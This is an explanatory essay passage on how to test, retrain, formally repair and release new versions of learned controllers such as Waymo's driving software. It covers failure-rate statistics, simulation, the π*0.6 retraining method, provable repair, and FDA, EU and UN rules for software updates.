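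### Why old miles don't count for a new version

Safety evidence belongs to the version that produced it. This matters because evidence about rare failures takes a very long time to collect.

If a machine fails at an average rate of r per mile, and failures occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

An assessor who has seen no failures wants the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record. By convention, she looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

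e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. A million miles without a failure is therefore enough to be fairly confident that the rate is below three per million miles. Showing that it is below one per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of deaths on American roads, takes 300 million miles without a failure. If one failure occurs along the way, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the test requires about 474 million miles in total.

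All those miles must come from the same system under similar conditions. If each of the 3,067 recalled cars drove 150 miles a day, an invented but plausible figure, together they would cover about 460,000 miles a day and take about 21 months to reach 300 million. The version with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months, in which the fleet would have covered about 28 million miles. Even no failures over that distance would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one per 9 million miles.

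A company that updates its software every few weeks will never prove a very low failure rate for any single version by driving alone. It has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one that some of the earlier evidence still applies. This argument is strongest when the changed part can't affect the part the evidence is about. If engineers retrain a policy but don't change an independent braking system, their tests of the brakes remain valid. In Waymo's August release, a change to prediction altered what the car did in a situation that the yielding features already covered, so companies should be careful not to rely on this argument too easily.

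### What simulation and staged tests can add

Engineers can get evidence faster by concentrating on the situations where failures happen. The failure rate per mile is a sum over situations:

r = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ

Here fᵢ is how often situation i occurs per mile, and pᵢ is the chance that the machine fails in it. Suppose a car meets a signalling school bus once every 5,000 miles, and the company wants to show that the car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 of them. By the same rule of three, the car needs 3,000 encounters without a violation. That takes 15 million miles on ordinary roads, but a team with a bus could stage 3,000 encounters on a test track in a few months.

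The staged encounters should vary as much as real ones do in the street, the weather, the type of bus, the pattern of its lights, the direction of approach and the behaviour of other traffic. Three thousand stops by the same bus on a sunny afternoon are close to one test repeated 3,000 times. The result also applies only to school buses. The sum above includes situations that nobody has thought of, and staged tests provide no evidence about those.

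Simulation can easily vary a scene and produce hundreds of millions of miles in a short time. The 3/n rule doesn't apply directly to those miles, because it accounts only for chance. If the simulated bus lights are brighter than real ones, the car may stop every time in simulation and still fail to stop on the road, and more simulation will repeat the same mistake. Engineers can check for this by staging some of the same encounters in simulation and with a real car, then comparing the car's speed and position second by second. If the two agree in 200 varied cases, engineers have more reason to trust the simulator in similar cases.

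A simulator also has to model the whole system, including remote staff who sometimes give wrong answers. Simulating only the driving software could not have revealed the problem of 12 January. NHTSA seems to have recognised this early. In its information request, it defined the system to include software and data off the vehicle, and asked exactly what role remote assistance plays.

### Robots that learn from their own failures

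Retraining can still be useful despite these limits. Good demonstrations contain little information about the mistakes a policy will make, and recordings of those mistakes are the most direct way to teach the policy about them. In November 2025, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that learns from its own successful and failed attempts. The method has four steps.

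1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person sometimes takes over to correct it, and someone labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from the camera images, how much longer the task will take. A failure counts as a very long time.
3. For each short stretch of movement, the method calculates whether the robot got closer to finishing than expected, and labels the movement as good or bad.
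4. The policy trains on all the movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, its operators always set the label to "good".

The quantity in the third step is called the advantage. With one point lost for each time step, it is

A = −N + V(t + N) − V(t)

where N is the length of the stretch and V is the estimated number of steps remaining, with a minus sign. Suppose a robot making coffee has an estimated 40 steps to go. If it has 22 to go after ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 22 + 40 = 8, so the movement was better than expected. If it drops the cup and has 60 to go, the advantage is −10 − 60 + 40 = −30. The policy can then learn what dropping a cup looks like without learning to do it.

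Physical Intelligence reports that on some of its hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of jobs the robot finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes for a factory. In one experiment, the team retrained the policy to correct a single fault, folding T-shirts with the collar in the wrong place. The retrained policy succeeded in 97% of attempts.

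The T-shirt result is the most relevant here because it shows that retraining can remove a chosen fault from a large model. But folding shirts suits the method unusually well, because a robot can fold hundreds in a few days, a person can judge each one at a glance, and a bad fold harms nobody. A developer can't let a car pass hundreds of school buses to find out what goes wrong. Halving the failure rate is a large gain for a laundry robot, but a controller that failed once in 100 operations would still fail once in 200.

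The method doesn't identify the cause of a failure either. It shows the policy which movements came before the failure, and training finds some change that avoids them. This hardly matters for a robot handling a shirt, but a hospital would want to know whether the new version of a surgical robot recognises the duct better or has only learned to be careful under the training room's lighting.

### Repairs with a proof

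Some researchers have tried to replace retraining with a calculation that proves the result. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and the acceptable outputs for each. The computer then searches for the smallest change in the weights that produces an acceptable output for every input in the set.

Consider a tiny network that decides whether a stopped car should pull away. Its last layer calculates a score from two numbers, h₁ and h₂, that come from the layer before:

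score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

The car pulls away if the score is above zero. The weights are 1 and −1. In scene A the two numbers are (1, 2), so the score is −1 and the car waits, as it should. In scene B they are (3, 2), so the score is 1 and the car wrongly pulls away. The smallest correction uses the same formula as steering a robot through its activations, but applies it to the weights:

change = −1 × (3, 2) / (3² + 2²) = (−0.23, −0.15)

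With the new weights, 0.77 and −1.15, the score is −1.54 in scene A and exactly zero in scene B, so the car waits in both.

The proof can also cover every scene between A and B. Many networks are built from straight-line pieces, and within one piece the score of any mixture of two scenes is the same mixture of their scores. So if A and B are in the same piece and neither scores above zero, no scene between them can, and the engineer only has to check A and B.

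The repair is guaranteed only for scenes in the set. In a third scene with the numbers (4, 3), the old score was 1 and the car correctly pulled away from an empty junction. The new score is −0.38, so the car stays where it is. A proven repair can therefore cause a regression, so the engineer needs to run the same tests of other behaviour as after retraining.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) turned this idea into a general method that can change any single layer. They used it to correct how image classifiers labeled lists of individual pictures, and also applied it to a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The aircraft network has only five inputs, and to repair whole regions they still worked with two-dimensional slices.

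The difficulty grows quickly because each added input doubles the number of corners of a box-shaped region. Five inputs give 32 corners, 20 give more than a million, and the 6 million values in a camera frame give far too many to check. A large network also divides the region into an enormous number of straight-line pieces, each with its own corners. The engineer couldn't state what she wanted to prove either, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a signalling school bus.

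Proofs are more practical where a small part of the machine works with named quantities. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong controller by adding one question to a decision tree, and a solver then proved that the repaired controller never lost. A car maker could similarly prove that the planner never moves the car while the value "bus signalling" is true. But on 12 January, the car requested that value from a person and received the wrong one, so it would still have passed the bus without breaking the proven rule.

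### A procedure for releasing a new version

A release procedure can help a company find out earlier that a fix has failed, though it can't remove these limits. The procedure needs five steps, and the company should write down the pass marks before it sees any results.

1. **State the suspected cause so that a test could refute it.** Waymo's explanation implies that a car will drive off only when it calculates that it is blocking the bus. Engineers should list every known violation and mark those that the explanation covers. If it covers 12 out of 19, they need a second explanation before they call the problem solved.
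2. **Test the cause directly.** The team varies the suspected cause and keeps the rest of the scene the same, including in places and weather that the new training data didn't contain. The old version should fail these tests. If it passes them, they don't reproduce the fault, and a pass by the new version means little.
3. **Run the regression suite.** This is a fixed collection of scenes that earlier versions handled correctly, together with every past failure. The team compares the two versions scene by scene and has a person review each new failure. It also keeps some scenes hidden from the people who do the training, who might otherwise tune the policy to the suite.
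4. **Release the new version to a few machines.** The company sets the length of this stage in relevant encounters, such as stopped school buses, and records all of them, including those that went well.
5. **Set a stop rule.** The rule names the number of failures that ends the trial, the person who can invoke it, and what the machines must then stop doing.

Waymo followed much of this order. Its engineers identified a cause, validated the correction and installed it in stages. But the 12-day rollout was too short to show much about such a rare event. At Austin's earlier rate of 19 violations in 87 days, and with half of the cars updated on average, the updated cars would have committed about 1.3 filmed violations even if the fix had done nothing. The chance of seeing none would have been about 27%.

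The stop rule involves a similar calculation. Suppose a company aims for at most one violation per 1,000 school buses, and the limited release covers 500 buses. A version that only just meets the target has a 39% chance of at least one violation and a 1.4% chance of three or more. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance of three or more rises to about 88%. Stopping at the third violation separates good versions from bad ones fairly well, but the release would continue after the first two times a car passed a school bus.

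A company can avoid that choice by starting with a small response. After one violation, it could keep its cars away from school routes while buses are running, as Austin had requested, and continue normal service for the rest of the day. Waymo has accepted similar restrictions elsewhere. In November 2026, it stopped driving on all US freeways while it worked on a fix for cars that entered closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). California had already barred its cars from freeways there. When Waymo filed a recall for a fault on flooded roads, it had already installed an "interim remedy" in every affected car, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

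### Rules for changing an approved machine

Waymo did not need permission to install either the August release or the November fix, because American car makers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA generally intervenes after something has gone wrong. As a result, Waymo introduced the fault without an outside check, but could also correct it within weeks of finding it.

A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. If the device has a controller that improves with data, each round of training could require a new application. The FDA therefore allows a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans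 for AI in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it, with pass marks for each test. The third assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and together. For example, an insulin pump maker could plan to retrain its dosing network every six months on new glucose records, and to release the new version only if low blood sugar becomes no more common in any age group and no single dose exceeds a fixed limit.

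This closely matches the release procedure, and it makes the company choose its pass marks before it has an update to defend. It works best for improvements the company can foresee. The company can't describe in advance how it will repair a fault it doesn't know about, and a repair outside the plan may need a new application while patients are still using the faulty version. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision, under which changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications.

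UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for cars in the EU and many other places, but not in the US. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates. Before each update, it must work out whether the new software affects anything the authorities approved, such as steering, brakes or automated driving. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. An identification number links the software in each car to the approval that covers it, so an investigator can establish which version the car was running.

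The regulation requires the manufacturer to judge in advance what an update will affect, and this is the hardest part with a learned controller. Waymo's August release nominally changed a prediction method, so an engineer who filled in the form honestly might not have listed school buses among the things it would affect.

If an update fails to install, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects drivers from an interrupted download, but not from an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive badly. A company can guard against that by keeping the last trusted version ready to reinstall, although reinstalling it also brings back every fault that the newer version had fixed.
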